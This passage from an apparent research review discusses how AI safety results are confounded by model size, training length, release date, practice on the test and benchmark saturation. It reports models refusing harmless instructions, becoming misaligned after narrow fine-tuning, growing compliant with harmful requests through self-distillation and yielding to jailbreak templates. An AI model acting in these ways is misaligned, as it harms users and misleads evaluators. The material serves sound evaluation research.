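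According to Schreiber and Goldstein, a 2025 study by Dickson found the opposite trend, with larger models less misaligned (a correlation of −0.63 among models with 1 billion to 32 billion parameters). If size made no difference, chance would produce a correlation at least that strong about 7% of the time, so the result isn't statistically significant. Schreiber and Goldstein argue that it is compatible with a size threshold, since both studies found little misalignment in small models. That is possible, but then the evidence that model size affects misalignment from insecure code comes almost entirely from four models.

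The link was stronger when the pair fine-tuned 12 models on reckless medical advice, with a correlation of 0.90. But all 12 became misaligned, including the smallest, so any threshold at 200 billion parameters applies only to some kinds of training data. The misalignment is also less clearly emergent in this experiment, because the test includes questions about human safety, which overlap with the training material. Both experiments used largely the same models, so something else about the largest ones could still explain the link.

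### The task comes first and misalignment later

The saved versions show when misalignment appeared during training. For each affected run, Schreiber and Goldstein found the last version that did not differ significantly from its secure-code control. They then measured how much of the task it had learned by testing how secure its code was:

Task progress = (initial security − current security) / (initial security − final security)

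If a model's security score fell from 80 to 20 over the whole run and was 26 in the saved version, the saved version had learned 54/60, or 90%, of the task.

On average, the models had learned 93% of the task before misalignment appeared. Stopping training at that point (early stopping) avoided detectable misalignment while keeping at least 90% of task performance in five of the seven affected runs, and 75% and 87% in the other two. Comparing only the finished models would have made the misalignment seem to result from the training data alone, when it also depended on the length of training.

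However, "avoided" may be too strong. A version counted as safe if its difference from the control wasn't significant, but a real difference can fail to reach significance. The first Llama 3.1 70B run was never misaligned by this rule, although it ended almost a full point below its control. The rule also picks the latest version that passes, so one chance result late in training could make misalignment seem to start later than it did.

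Early stopping also seems to have hidden misalignment in one model instead of preventing it. With added instructions to be malicious, evil or insecure, the early-stopped version of Qwen3-235B gave misaligned answers 43% to 48% of the time, compared with 52% to 53% for the fully trained version and 21% to 27% for the secure-code control. The early-stopped version of DeepSeek-V3.1 was closer to its control.

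Misalignment doesn't always come late. With the medical data, it appeared after an average of 39% of training progress, measured by the fall in training loss (the model's prediction error on its training data). No model reached 90% of that progress without becoming misaligned. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (2026) tried different learning schedules for one narrow fine-tuning task and found no strong runs that were better aligned at a similar or lower training loss. This is consistent with the insecure-code result, since stopping early usually leaves the loss higher, but it suggests that changing the schedule may not be enough if a developer needs the lowest possible loss.

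### Did the larger models get more training?

All the open models trained for the same number of steps, but Schreiber and Goldstein set the learning rate, which controls the size of each update, separately for each model. In their GPT-4o experiment, cutting the learning rate to 3% of the default reduced severity from 2.38 to 0.56, while the model kept 97.7% of its task performance. This 1.82-point drop is as large as the entire effect in DeepSeek-V3.1-Base. If the rule for setting learning rates gave the largest models relatively strong updates, it could account for some of the link between model size and misalignment.

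Even with perfectly matched updates, models trained for the same number of steps could be overtrained by different amounts. DeepSeek-V3.1 had learned at least 93% of the task by step 8 in both runs, with most of the training still to come. Llama 3.1 70B had learned only 87% by step 28 in its affected run. If misalignment grows mainly after a model has learned the task, models that learn faster have more time to develop it. As with equal numbers of RLHF steps, this extra overtraining counts as an effect of size only if larger models learn faster because of their size and not because of the learning rate. Researchers could estimate how much the overtraining contributes by comparing models a fixed number of steps after each reaches 90% task progress.

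Starting alignment could also explain the size effect. Models that were better aligned before fine-tuning lost more alignment when trained on insecure code (r = −0.60, unchanged after adjusting for size), and the main text presents starting alignment as a second predictor of emergent misalignment. But in an appendix, it did not predict the gap between the insecure and secure copies (r = −0.15, p = 0.50). Better-aligned models seem to lose more alignment in any fine-tuning, and comparing them with their secure copies removes most of that difference. Starting alignment is therefore a weaker objection to the size effect than the learning rates or the small number of large models.

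### Separating misalignment from lost capability

Fine-tuning can also make a model less competent, and a judge may mistake confused or wrong answers for misaligned ones. In *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026) built a benchmark called EMERGE to tell the two apart. They fine-tuned eight open models on 13 datasets and tested them on 3,202 items for eight kinds of bad behaviour, including deception, sycophancy and discrimination.

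Each of 12 datasets has a control model that was trained with the same settings and seed on the same prompts, but with good answers instead of bad ones. If the training procedure or the choice of prompts caused the bad behaviour, the controls would show it too, but they hardly changed. The exception is the insecure-code dataset, which shares less than 5% of its prompts with its secure-code control, so a difference between those two could partly reflect the coding tasks instead of the security of the code. Schreiber and Goldstein's comparison of secure-code controls with insecure code may have the same problem.

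A matched control alone can't rule out capability loss, because training on wrong answers may damage a model's knowledge in a way that training on right answers doesn't. EMERGE therefore tests science knowledge, arithmetic and instruction following before and after fine-tuning. It flags any model that loses more than five percentage points of capability while becoming more misaligned. It also excludes test items from the same subject area as the training data, so a model trained on bad medical advice gets no medical questions.

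| Model | Parameters (billions) | Average rise in misalignment | Change in capability (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ministral 3 14B | 14 | 0.565 | −6.7 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 70 | 0.306 | −1.7 |
| Qwen3-8B | 8 | 0.236 | +1.0 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 12 | 0.220 | +1.3 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 4 | 0.217 | −5.9 |
| Qwen3-32B | 32 | 0.197 | +0.6 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 31 | 0.079 | +0.3 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 27 | 0.001 | +0.2 |

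Ministral became the most misaligned and also lost the most capability, so some of its misalignment score may reflect that loss. But Gemma 3 4B lost almost as much capability with a much smaller rise in misalignment, while Llama 3.3 70B had the second-largest rise and lost little capability. Lost capability is therefore unlikely to explain the overall pattern.

EMERGE scores only coherent answers, which creates a selection effect. Qwen3-8B's share of coherent answers fell by 26.5 percentage points, and the remaining answers may not be typical of the model.

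Domingues and colleagues found no clear relationship with size, and the rank correlation in this table is only −0.12. Within the Qwen3 and Gemma 3 families, the larger and smaller models had similar averages. These results don't contradict a threshold at 200 billion parameters, since no model here is that large. The team also used only one seed for each combination of model and dataset, so it couldn't measure variation between runs.

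Using one learning rate for every model also did not make the training equal. Qwen3.8-27B barely changed, possibly because of its unusual architecture. The team trained small add-on weights and left the original ones fixed, and in this model the add-ons reached the attention components in only 16 of 64 layers. The same recipe may have had less effect on it, in which case its near-zero score is little evidence of how robust its safety training is.

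### Change from the start and final score

EMERGE measures how far each model moved from its own starting point, as a share of the room it had to get worse. If r is the rate of bad behaviour, the formula is:

Change as a share of the room left = (r after − r before) / (1 − r before)

Which model looks safest can depend on whether we use this measure, the plain change or the final score. In this invented example, a different model looks safest on each measure.

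| Invented model | Unsafe before | Unsafe after | Change in points | Share of the room left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 70% | 85% | +15 | 0.50 |
| Large | 30% | 65% | +35 | 0.50 |

The large model is still safer after training, with an unsafe rate of 65% against the small model's 85%, although its rate rose by 35 points and the small model's by 15. Each rate rose by half of its remaining distance to 100%. A buyer choosing between the finished models needs the final rates, while a researcher studying the effect of fine-tuning needs a measure of change. The proportional measure isn't necessarily better than the change in points, because using it means treating a rise from 70% to 85% as equal in seriousness to one from 30% to 65%.

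Abdel Sadek, Di Gennaro and Yang (2026) faced this problem in *Progressive Misalignment Can Emerge from Benign Recursive Self-Distillation*, which used six Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 32 billion parameters. In self-distillation, a model learns to give the same answers without a cue that it would give with one. In the recursive version, the updated model provides the answers for the next round of training.

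The team used 20 harmful requests that the models initially refused or answered safely, and the single word "Excellent" as the cue. Although the word doesn't ask for anything harmful, Qwen3 14B's compliance with the requests in SORRY-Bench rose from 31% to 97%. When the team kept repeating the process with answers from the original model instead of the updated one, compliance didn't rise. This suggests that small shifts built up from round to round.

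Smaller models complied with more harmful requests to begin with, so Abdel Sadek and colleagues compared changes instead of final scores. The smallest model became slightly safer, and the rise in compliance grew with size, reaching 64 percentage points for the 32-billion-parameter model. Models that started with higher compliance had less room to rise, which could exaggerate the differences between models that got worse but can't explain why the smallest model improved. The trend may also flatten at the top of the range, because the 14-billion-parameter model already rose 66 points, from 31% to 97%.

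The team suggests that larger models respond more strongly to a cue, which gives each round of training a stronger signal. This response would then be a mediator between size and misalignment. But the comparison doesn't hold the amount of training constant. For each run, the team discarded versions that produced too much gibberish and reported the remaining one with the highest combined score for harmful compliance on a separate set of questions. If small models started producing too much gibberish sooner, they had fewer rounds to become misaligned. Plotting compliance after every round for each model size would show whether larger models become misaligned faster or just stay coherent for longer.

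## Newer models that look safer: release date and practice on the test

Researchers who fine-tune models themselves know how much training each one received. Developers seldom publish this information for finished products, but they do publish release dates. Newer models often get better safety scores. Better safety training may contribute to this, but other things also change over time.

### A robot in a hospital room

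Nakao and Takemoto (2026), in *Benchmarking the Safety of Large Language Models for Robotic Health Attendant Control*, tested 72 language models as the controller of a simulated robot that attends to hospital patients. Each prompt gave the model a description of the room, a list of 11 robot skills and one harmful instruction, such as to ignore a ringing alarm or give one patient another's medication. The model could refuse or reply with a plan of action. GPT-5.4 judged the responses to all 270 instructions against the American Medical Association's ethical principles. A model's violation rate is the share of its responses that broke at least one principle. The rates ranged from 6.3% to 98.1% and averaged 54.4%.

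Violations fell with release date and, less steeply, with model size. A negative correlation in this table means that newer or larger models broke the principles less often. Anyone can download an open-weight model, while a proprietary model runs only on services its developer controls.

| Models | Factor | Rank correlation with violation rate |
|---|---|---|
| All 72 | Release date | −0.612 |
| 26 proprietary | Release date | −0.403 |
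| 46 open-weight | Release date | −0.463 |
| 46 open-weight | Size | −0.357 |

The first and last rows cover different models, so the large gap between them doesn't show that date matters far more than size. Among the open-weight models alone, the gap is about 0.1, which could easily be chance. The figure for all 72 models is stronger than for either group, probably because the proprietary models were both newer and safer on average.

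To separate size from date, the pair fitted a linear mixed-effects model to 45 open-weight models:

violation rate = baseline + a × size + b × release date + family adjustment + error

Size here is the logarithm of the parameter count. Size and date are both measured in standard deviations, where one standard deviation is a typical distance from the average. The family adjustment moves all models in a family, such as Llama, up or down together.

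The estimated violation rate was 10.5 percentage points lower (95% interval 5.5 to 15.4) for a model one standard deviation larger, and 13.0 points lower (8.5 to 17.6) for a model one standard deviation newer. The intervals overlap so much that the data don't show which factor matters more. A second analysis of all 12,150 individual responses gave similar results, but it adds little independent evidence because the responses came from the same 45 models.

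Average violation rates by model family ranged from 13.5% for Claude to 80.7% for Llama, with Gemini at 28.0%, GPT at 36.9%, Qwen at 63.4% and Gemma at 64.4%. The median was 23.7% for proprietary models and 72.8% for open-weight ones. GPT-3.5 Turbo, an old proprietary model, had a rate of 93.3%, so proprietary models aren't automatically safe. GPT models wrote most of the instructions and judged the answers, which may have biased the results, but a bias in favour of GPT models can't explain why Claude did best.

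The mixed-effects model estimated zero variation between families after accounting for size and date. Nakao and Takemoto infer that the open-weight families differ mainly because some contain larger or newer models, but they call this only suggestive because the analysis had just four families. With the variation estimated at zero, the result is the same as that of an ordinary regression that ignores family. The analysis excludes Claude, Gemini and GPT, because their developers don't publish model sizes. This means it can't explain the gap between proprietary and open-weight models, which is one of the largest in the study.

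The pair also gave the models harmless versions of the same instructions. Across all 72 models, the violation rate had almost no correlation with the rate of refusing harmless instructions (−0.099), so low violation rates don't simply reflect indiscriminate refusal. Within the Claude and Gemini families, however, models that broke the principles less tended to refuse more harmless instructions. The correlations were −0.893 for Claude and −0.821 for Gemini, with seven models in each family. Greater caution may therefore account for some of the improvement in newer Claude models.

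### The same trend in M-ALERT

Friedrich, Tedeschi and colleagues (2024) give a simpler example in *LLMs Lost in Translation*. They tested about 40 models on M-ALERT, a benchmark with 15,000 prompts in each of five languages on subjects such as crime, hate and drugs. In an appendix, they plot safety scores against release dates. They observe that newer models tend to be safer and suggest that this reflects continuing safety efforts, but they give no correlation and don't adjust for size or developer.

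Some of the dates also look wrong. The team's list dates most of its Qwen2.5 models to 28 June 2024, but *AI Can Learn Scientific Taste* (2026) gives 19 September 2024 for the chat versions. An error of under three months wouldn't reverse a strong trend, but Qwen2.5 models make up about a third of the list.

Models released around the same time can also differ greatly in safety. Meta's Llama 3 8B and Cohere's Aya 23 8B came out five weeks apart and have the same number of parameters. The chat version of Llama gave safe responses 96.7% of the time, while Aya averaged about 66% across the five languages.

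### What rises with the date

Release date is a proxy for everything that changes over time, including general capability, post-training methods, safety budgets and exposure to published tests. Friedrich and colleagues raise the possibility that some models trained on prompts from the English benchmark behind M-ALERT, which had been public for more than six months and which some large developers openly report using. Nakao and Takemoto created their instructions for their own study, so exposure to those exact instructions is very unlikely to explain their trend, though the models may still have been trained to refuse similar requests.

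When two predictors rise together, a regression can estimate their combined effect well but still fail to separate their individual effects. Suppose four models have known levels of capability and safety effort, each on a scale from 0 to 100. The last three columns each give a possible set of safety scores.

| Invented model | Capability | Safety effort | Scores, case 1 | Scores, case 2 | Scores, case 3 |
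|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 40 | 40 | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| 2024 | 50 | 60 | 65 | 60 | 70 |
| 2025 | 60 | 50 | 65 | 70 | 60 |
| 2026 | 70 | 70 | 80 | 80 | 80 |

Capability and effort have a correlation of 0.8. In the case 1 regression, each point of capability or effort adds 0.5 points of safety. In case 2, each point of capability adds one point and effort adds nothing, and in case 3 the reverse is true. Yet cases 2 and 3 differ from case 1 by only five points in two scores, which is well within the noise of many safety tests. In all three cases, raising capability and effort together by one point adds one point of safety.

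A correlation of r between two predictors multiplies the standard error of each estimated effect by 1/√(1 − r²). The factor is 1.7 at r = 0.8 and 3.2 at r = 0.95, where a study would need about ten times as many models to recover the lost precision.

Size and release date can't have been closely correlated among the 45 models in the robotic-attendant study, because their standard errors were 0.025 and 0.023, and unrelated predictors would have given about 0.022. Separating date from capability is harder, because newer models are more capable than older ones of the same size. Nakao and Takemoto cite an estimate that capability per parameter doubles about every 3.5 months. At that rate, a new model would match a year-older model with about eleven times as many parameters. The 13-point effect of date therefore combines gains in capability with better safety training and anything else that changed,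 and the study has no measurements that could separate them.

For the same reason, adjusting for date would remove much of any effect of capability, which has mostly risen over time.

### Practising the task without seeing the questions

One way a model can be exposed to a test is contamination, in which test material enters the training data. *BAITBENCH* (2026) describes how this can happen even when a developer searches for exact copies, because the search misses paraphrased questions and other datasets may derive from the benchmark.

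*Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence* (Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt, 2024) studies a less obvious form of practice on the test. Developers train on the test task when they use knowledge of what the test requires, without necessarily using any of its questions. They might add question-and-answer examples to pre-training, or choose the mixture of web text that gives the best benchmark results. *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025) automates this choice with a classifier that picks documents resembling benchmark examples and, by default, keeps the top 10% of the text. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues consider such practices acceptable, or at least unavoidable, but show that they can make newer models look better than they are.

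The team compared 56 base models with 70 million to 70 billion parameters on MMLU and GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. It divided them at November 2023, because developers' reports from around then begin to mention instruction data in pre-training. It then fitted this equation to the scores:

accuracy = r + α × max(0, log C − c) + θ × N

Here r is the accuracy of random guessing, C is pre-training compute and c is the value of log C at which models start to beat guessing. N is 1 for newer models and 0 for older ones, so θ is the newer models' average lead at equal compute.

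Next, the team fine-tuned every model on the same task data and tested it again. It used about 100,000 multiple-choice questions from other benchmarks for MMLU and about 600,000 mathematics examples for GSM8K. The older models improved much more than the newer ones.

| Test | Newer models' lead at equal compute |
|---|---|
| MMLU, usual format | about 7 points |
| GSM8K | about 19 points |
| Both tests, after the same fine-tuning | small, not significant |
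| ARC and HellaSwag, usual format | small, not significant |
| ARC and HellaSwag, rewritten as multiple choice | large, similar to MMLU |
| The rewritten tests, after fine-tuning on the MMLU practice data | no significant lead |
| MMLU, without a list of options | small, not significant |

ARC contains school science questions and HellaSwag tests common sense. In their usual format, the prompt doesn't list the options, and the tester compares the probabilities the model assigns to each answer as a continuation. The newer models led only when the prompt listed the options. This fits practice with multiple-choice questions better than memorisation of MMLU's questions, which should not have given the models a lead on other tests once those were put in MMLU's format.

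The team also created the gap artificially by fine-tuning copies of older models on the task data. The copies outscored the originals by slightly more than newer models had outscored older ones, and fine-tuning both groups further removed the gap.

The evidence is stronger for MMLU than for GSM8K. Changing a question's format doesn't teach a model anything, so the format experiments show directly that the newer models' lead on MMLU came largely from skill at multiple choice. Fine-tuning on 600,000 mathematics examples, however, may teach a model mathematics. Equal GSM8K scores afterwards therefore show that older models could catch up with little extra training, but not that they were as good at mathematics before fine-tuning.

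These results matter for safety comparisons because the capability scores come from benchmarks such as MMLU. After the adjustment, models moved by an average of 4.8 places in the MMLU ranking and 7.7 in the GSM8K ranking, and one moved 21 places. Qwen 1.5, the largest family in the Safetywashing study, had looked better than Llama 2 and the older Pythia family, but after fine-tuning, all three improved with compute in much the same way. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues report similar results for 36 instruction-tuned and chat models.

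Practice with multiple-choice questions could create part of the link between capability and TruthfulQA scores, since it should raise scores on both MMLU and the multiple-choice version of TruthfulQA.

Practice can also move apparent size thresholds. The older models began to beat guessing on MMLU at about 10²² operations of training compute, roughly the amount used to train a Pythia model with 6.9 billion parameters. After 64,000 practice examples, the threshold fell to about 6 × 10²⁰ operations, roughly the amount for a Pythia model with 410 million parameters. A threshold in a safety study, such as the one Ganguli and colleagues reported for moral self-correction, may depend just as much on training.

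### Giving every model the same practice

Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt (2026) generalized this adjustment in *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings*. They fine-tuned 61 models in the same way for each of 24 benchmarks before testing them, because existing benchmarks often rank models differently even when they are meant to test similar skills. They call the result a model's potential. After equal practice, even rankings within a family that had disagreed strongly agreed almost perfectly. A single number for each model also came close to reproducing the whole table of scores. This supports using one capability score, as long as all the models have had equal practice.

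The method needs suitable practice data, and the choice of data can change the result. In *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks*, Wang and Heckel (2026) fine-tuned one small mathematics model on 1,000 examples from each of four sources. Its accuracy on the MATH500 test varied by more than 16 percentage points depending on the source.

In March 2026 they proposed a version that needs only one example with a known answer. Reinforcement learning on this example first teaches the model the format. The model then answers each of the benchmark's own questions several times, and training rewards its most common answer, without using the answer key. The choice of starting example changed accuracy on MATH500 by less than one point. Training on the test questions could inflate the scores, so they also trained models on half of the questions and tested them on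 the other half. The results were almost the same.

Wang and Heckel used this method to compare Qwen2.5-Math 7B with versions that other teams had trained further for reasoning. In published results, those versions scored an average of about 27 percentage points higher than the base model. The gap almost disappeared after all the models received the same preparation, but models trained on a stronger model's reasoning, such as DeepSeek-R1-Distill, kept an advantage.

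The pair concludes that many reported gains in reasoning come from familiarity with the task. The published scores came from several teams, so differences in test settings may account for part of the original gap. The preparation was also reinforcement learning on mathematics problems, much like the training some of the other versions had already received, so it may have taught the base model something new as well as revealing what it could already do.

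### Why equal practice suits safety tests poorly

Practice can help an unprepared model show what it can do, which is what a capability test is meant to measure. Most safety tests are meant to measure what a model tends to do, and practice can change that tendency. Suppose a tester fine-tuned all 72 robot controllers on the same 10,000 examples of refusing harmful orders. GPT-3.5 Turbo might then refuse nearly everything, but a hospital couldn't use its new score to judge the released model, which broke the ethical principles 93.3% of the time.

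M-ALERT shows how much safety tuning can hide differences between base models. Friedrich and colleagues scored 13 base models and their chat versions. The base models responded safely 60.5% to 88.0% of the time, while 12 of the 13 chat versions did so 95.8% to 99.1% of the time. The models' developers didn't all use the same training, and the 100% limit compresses the scores, but identical safety tuning would probably shrink the differences similarly.

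Practice data without refusals wouldn't solve the problem. Nakao and Takemoto compared 14 medically fine-tuned models with their general-purpose counterparts and found that violations fell in only seven of the pairs. Even among medical versions of Llama, the UltraMedical models became safer while the OpenBioLLM and Meditron3 models became less safe. A safety ranking after equal medical practice would therefore depend on which medical dataset the tester chose.

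Zhang and colleagues say that direct testing remains useful for judging how a model will perform as released, which is what a buyer or regulator usually wants to know about safety. Equal practice is better suited to tests of dangerous knowledge, since someone who wanted to misuse an open-weight model could fine-tune it too. It can also improve how a comparison measures capability. Researchers with access to each model's weights could fine-tune a copy for the capability test and run the safety test on the original.

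### New and private questions

Newly written questions reduce a model's prior exposure to the test without changing the model. *AI Can Learn Scientific Taste* points out that scientific papers published after a model's release can't have been in its pre-training data, and the same is true of anything else published after that date. The release date is therefore a safe cutoff even when the developer doesn't disclose when the training data ends.

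If old and new questions are equally difficult, testers can estimate how much exposure matters. For example, if newer models led older ones by 20 points on the public questions and by 8 on new ones that no model had seen, exposure would account for about 12 points of the lead. *FIRE-Bench* (2026), which has AI agents rediscover scientific findings, similarly compares scores on findings from before and after a model's knowledge cutoff at each level of difficulty. An agent using OpenAI's o4-mini scored 64.6 on easy tasks from before the cutoff and 42.1 on later ones, but on hard tasks it scored 12.2 before and 20.1 after. These scores are highly uncertain, and the full results show no consistent advantage for older findings.

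Developers can also search their own training data for test questions. *Scaling Agentic Data for Long-Horizon Terminal Intelligence* (2026) compares 1,535 training tasks with 3,251 benchmark items to check for exact matches, near-duplicates and similar meanings. Such a search can find copied questions, but it does not remove general practice on the same type of task.

General practice makes a model safer if it teaches the model to refuse harmful requests of every kind, but may not if the model only learns to recognise the style of a well-known benchmark. Testers can look for the difference by presenting the same harms in an unfamiliar form, much as Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues changed the format of ARC. In the robotic-attendant study, for example, models had to produce robot commands instead of conversation. A model that refuses a request in chat but carries it out as a robot command has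 learned to refuse a narrower range of requests than its chat score suggests.

Keeping the questions private delays exposure but may not prevent it. Testing a proprietary model usually means sending the questions to its developer's servers. Even if the developer never reads them, it can use repeated scores to guide its choices. *BAITBENCH* lists repeated use of the same hidden test as one way information about a test can reach a model. A developer that tries 20 versions and releases the one with the best score on the private test has partly fitted the model to that test, so the testers would need fresh questions for the final comparison.

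## Tests that have run out of room: saturated safety benchmarks

Fresh, private questions prevent models from being trained on a test's contents, but they don't guarantee that the test can rank the models. If every model refuses every harmful request in the test, all of them score 100%, even if one would fail once in a hundred requests and another once in ten thousand. Comparisons based on such a saturated benchmark can miss a real link between capability and safety, or make a link among weak models appear to continue among strong ones.

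### How to measure saturation

*When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) studies 60 text benchmarks and defines one as saturated if the top models' scores are too close to distinguish reliably and are near the highest level that models can reach on it. If the top scores are close together but well below that level, the benchmark has only stagnated, and a better kind of model may spread the scores out again.

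Their saturation index compares the gap between the best score, s₁, and the fifth-best, s₅, with the uncertainty in that gap:

index = exp(−(s₁ − s₅)² / (SE₁² + SE₅²)), where SE² = s(1 − s) / √n

Here n is the number of test items, and SE is the standard error, the typical size of the chance error in a score. An index near 1 means chance could easily explain the gap between the best and fifth-best models, while an index near 0 means the best model is clearly ahead.

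Suppose the best model scores 95% on a 1,000-item test and the fifth-best scores 93%. The index is 0.89, which Akhtar and colleagues class as high saturation. Their standard error formula divides by √n instead of the usual n, so that a few very large benchmarks don't look unsaturated just because of their size. With the usual formula, the index would be only 0.03.

This choice affects their main result, that 29 of the 60 benchmarks had high or very high saturation (an index of at least 0.7), including 14 with an index of at least 0.9. The usual formula would lower every index, so the count could only fall. The benchmarks would stay in nearly the same order (the rank correlation between the two versions is 0.92), but only 18% would stay in the same one of the team's five bands. The index is therefore better for ranking benchmarks than for counting saturated ones.

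The index also can't separate saturation from stagnation, because it uses the best observed score as the ceiling. If the best model scored 40% on the same 1,000 items and the fifth-best 38%, the index would be 0.97, higher than for the models at 95% and 93%. On a safety test, models that refuse only 40% of harmful requests need more safety work, while models that refuse nearly all of them may have mastered what the test covers. Akhtar and colleagues count saturation as progress when a valid test shows real mastery.

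Of the benchmarks more than five years old, 54.5% were saturated, compared with 42.9% of those less than two years old, but the trend with age was not statistically significant. Larger tests were less saturated, partly because the standard error in the formula shrinks as n grows. Private benchmarks were no less saturated than public ones, though the study included only four private benchmarks.

Nearly all 60 benchmarks test capability, with TruthfulQA and AIR-Bench the main exceptions, so the study can't be used to estimate how common saturation is among safety tests. It also covers only the top models of its time. In *EvalSafetyGap*, a survey of 373 studies, Ulurmak and Kurban (2026) point out that saturation depends on which models researchers compare and how they run the test. A benchmark that no longer separates the strongest models may still work well for small ones.

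### What a ceiling does to a trend

In this invented example, eight models take a safety test with 100 prompts. The third column shows how often each would answer safely over a very large number of prompts.

| Invented model | Capability | True rate of safe answers | Safe answers on the test |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 50% | 50 |
| B | 20 | 62% | 62 |
| C | 30 | 74% | 74 |
| D | 40 | 86% | 86 |
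| E | 50 | 99.5% | 99 |
| F | 60 | 99% | 98 |
| G | 70 | 98.5% | 98 |
| H | 80 | 98% | 99 |

The rank correlation between capability and test score is +0.89 across all the models, but the four weakest produce this trend. Among the four strongest, the correlation is zero, and true safety falls as capability rises. Model H fails four times as often as model E but has the same test score. Because the trend ends at model E, it is not evidence that an even stronger model would be safer.

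Replacing a saturated test with a harder one can make a safer model look less safe. Suppose a 2024 model gives safe answers to 96% of the prompts in an old test and would score 55% on a new, harder one. A 2026 model would score 99% on the old test and 80% on the new one. If its developer publishes only the new result, a reader who compares that 80% with the 2024 model's 96% will think that safety has declined.

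Maple, Yucel and colleagues (2026), in *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0*, measured how much results can differ between tests. They gave eight open-weight models 264 harmful prompts in plain wording, then rewrote the prompts with 11 known jailbreak techniques. The average unsafe rate rose from 11.1% to 18.7%. If one study had tested an older model on the plain prompts and another had tested an equally safe newer model on the rewritten ones, the newer model would have looked about 7.6 percentage points less safe. To avoid this error, testers can measure the difference between the old and new tests by running some of the same models on both.

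### Zero failures in 100 prompts

Even a perfect score leaves a lot of uncertainty. A model that fails each prompt independently with probability p has a (1 − p)ⁿ chance of passing all n prompts.

| True failure rate | No failures in 100 prompts | In 1,000 prompts | In 10,000 prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 37% | less than 0.01% | less than 0.01% |
| 0.5% | 61% | 0.7% | less than 0.01% |
| 0.1% | 90% | 37% | less than 0.01% |
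| 0.01% | 99% | 90% | 37% |

With 100 prompts, all four models would get perfect scores about 20% of the time, even though the first fails a hundred times as often as the last. In a million harmful requests, the first would fail about 10,000 times and the last about 100.

The same formula gives the highest failure rate still plausible after a perfect score. A model that fails 3% of the time has about a 5% chance of getting through 100 prompts without a failure, so a model with no failures in 100 prompts could plausibly have a true failure rate of up to about 3%. For 1,000 prompts, the limit is about 0.3%. Reports often leave out this uncertainty. Ulurmak and Kurban cite a review of 445 benchmark articles in which only 16% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results.

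### A ceiling in the agent-safety audit

Wang and colleagues encountered this problem when they audited agent-safety benchmarks. They first measured jailbreak resistance with a single role-play template called AIM, and 11 of 22 models refused every request. They then averaged the results over AIM and two other templates, which discourage the usual refusal phrases and tell the model how to begin its answer.

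With three templates, no model had a perfect score. The correlation with safety on AgentHarm rose from +0.50 to +0.72 after adjustment for capability. With only the first template, the two tests would have appeared to agree much less.

The ceiling probably explains only a small part of the increase. Even if half the models tie for first place, a rank correlation can reach about 0.94. If the AIM template otherwise measured the same thing as all three templates together, that many ties would reduce a correlation of 0.72 only to about 0.67. The choice of template seems to matter more. In the later set of results, AIM alone correlated with AgentHarm at +0.44, compared with +0.70 for the template that suppresses refusals and +0.62 for the one that dictates the opening. With only 19 models, some of these differences may be due to chance.

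### When the capability score saturates

A comparison can also fail because the capability test is saturated. Wang and colleagues based half of their capability score on 500 MMLU questions. Across all their models, MMLU scores had a standard deviation of 8.7 points. The chance error in one model's score was typically 1.6 points, which is too small to affect the overall ranking much.

Chance error could matter a great deal when only the strongest models are compared. Suppose several models score around 95% and their true scores have a standard deviation of only 1 point. On a 500-question test, the chance error in a score that high is also about 1 point, so as much as half of the variance in their scores could be noise. A true correlation of 0.60 between capability and safety would then appear as about 0.42.

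Saturated capability benchmarks also make it harder to adjust for capability, because models of different ability get almost the same score. An analyst may then attribute a difference in safety to the developer or its training when it comes from ability. Most of the benchmarks in Akhtar and colleagues' study test capability, so its results are more directly relevant to this problem than to saturated safety tests.

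### Difficulty depends on the model

A test's difficulty depends on the model taking it, and the trend with model size can change with difficulty. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026) found such a change in *The Hot Mess of AI*, which studied whether models repeat the same mistake or fail unpredictably. They asked each model the same question at least 30 times and divided its error into bias, the tendency to favour a particular wrong answer, and variance, the inconsistency between answers.

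error = bias² + variance

error-incoherence = variance / error

Suppose a small model has an error of 0.40, with 0.30 from bias and 0.10 from variance, and a larger model has an error of 0.20, with 0.10 from each. Error-incoherence rises from 25% to 50%, although the larger model has half the error and the same variance. Error-incoherence therefore measures how inconsistent the errors are, not how many there are.

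The team compared Alibaba's Qwen3 models, with up to 32 billion parameters, on MMLU questions. It grouped the questions by difficulty, measured by how long the largest model reasoned about them, since accuracy fell as reasoning grew longer. Larger models had lower error in every group. On the easiest questions, their errors also became more consistent. On the hardest questions, errors stayed about as consistent or became less so as model size increased, though this trend was noisy. A researcher who used only easy questions would conclude that larger models fail more predictably, while one who used only hard questions might conclude the opposite.

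In the paper's abstract, Hägele and colleagues stress that larger models are more incoherent in several settings. In a later summary, they call the relationship between intelligence and error-incoherence inconsistent, which fits the MMLU results better. MMLU tests knowledge, so these results don't show how model size affects harmful behaviour. Reasoning length also predicted error-incoherence better than model size did.

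The jailbreak results from Maple and colleagues show more directly that a safety test can be harder for some models than for others. Weighting each model equally, rewriting the prompts raised the unsafe rate by an average of about 21 percentage points in the three models with at most 31 billion parameters and by almost nothing in the five larger ones. Three of the larger models gave fewer unsafe answers to the rewritten prompts than to the plain ones.

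The larger models may have resisted the attacks, failed to understand the disguised requests, or refused because the prompts looked like jailbreaks, regardless of content. Maple and colleagues also mention errors by the automated judge as a possible reason, and call the difference between the size groups tentative because they tested so few models. The groups also contain models from different developers, so differences in safety training could explain the result.

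### Harder and adaptive tests

Adding harder items to a saturated test can separate some models but leave others nearly tied. *ForesightSafety Bench* (2026) found that most leading models rarely broke its rules when asked directly. Claude Haiku 4.5 had a violation rate of 0.00%, although DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale's was 11.67%. Under jailbreak attacks, DeepSeek's rate rose to 45.33%, and differences between models grew sharply. But the Claude models stayed close to zero, so even the harder test could barely distinguish them from one another.

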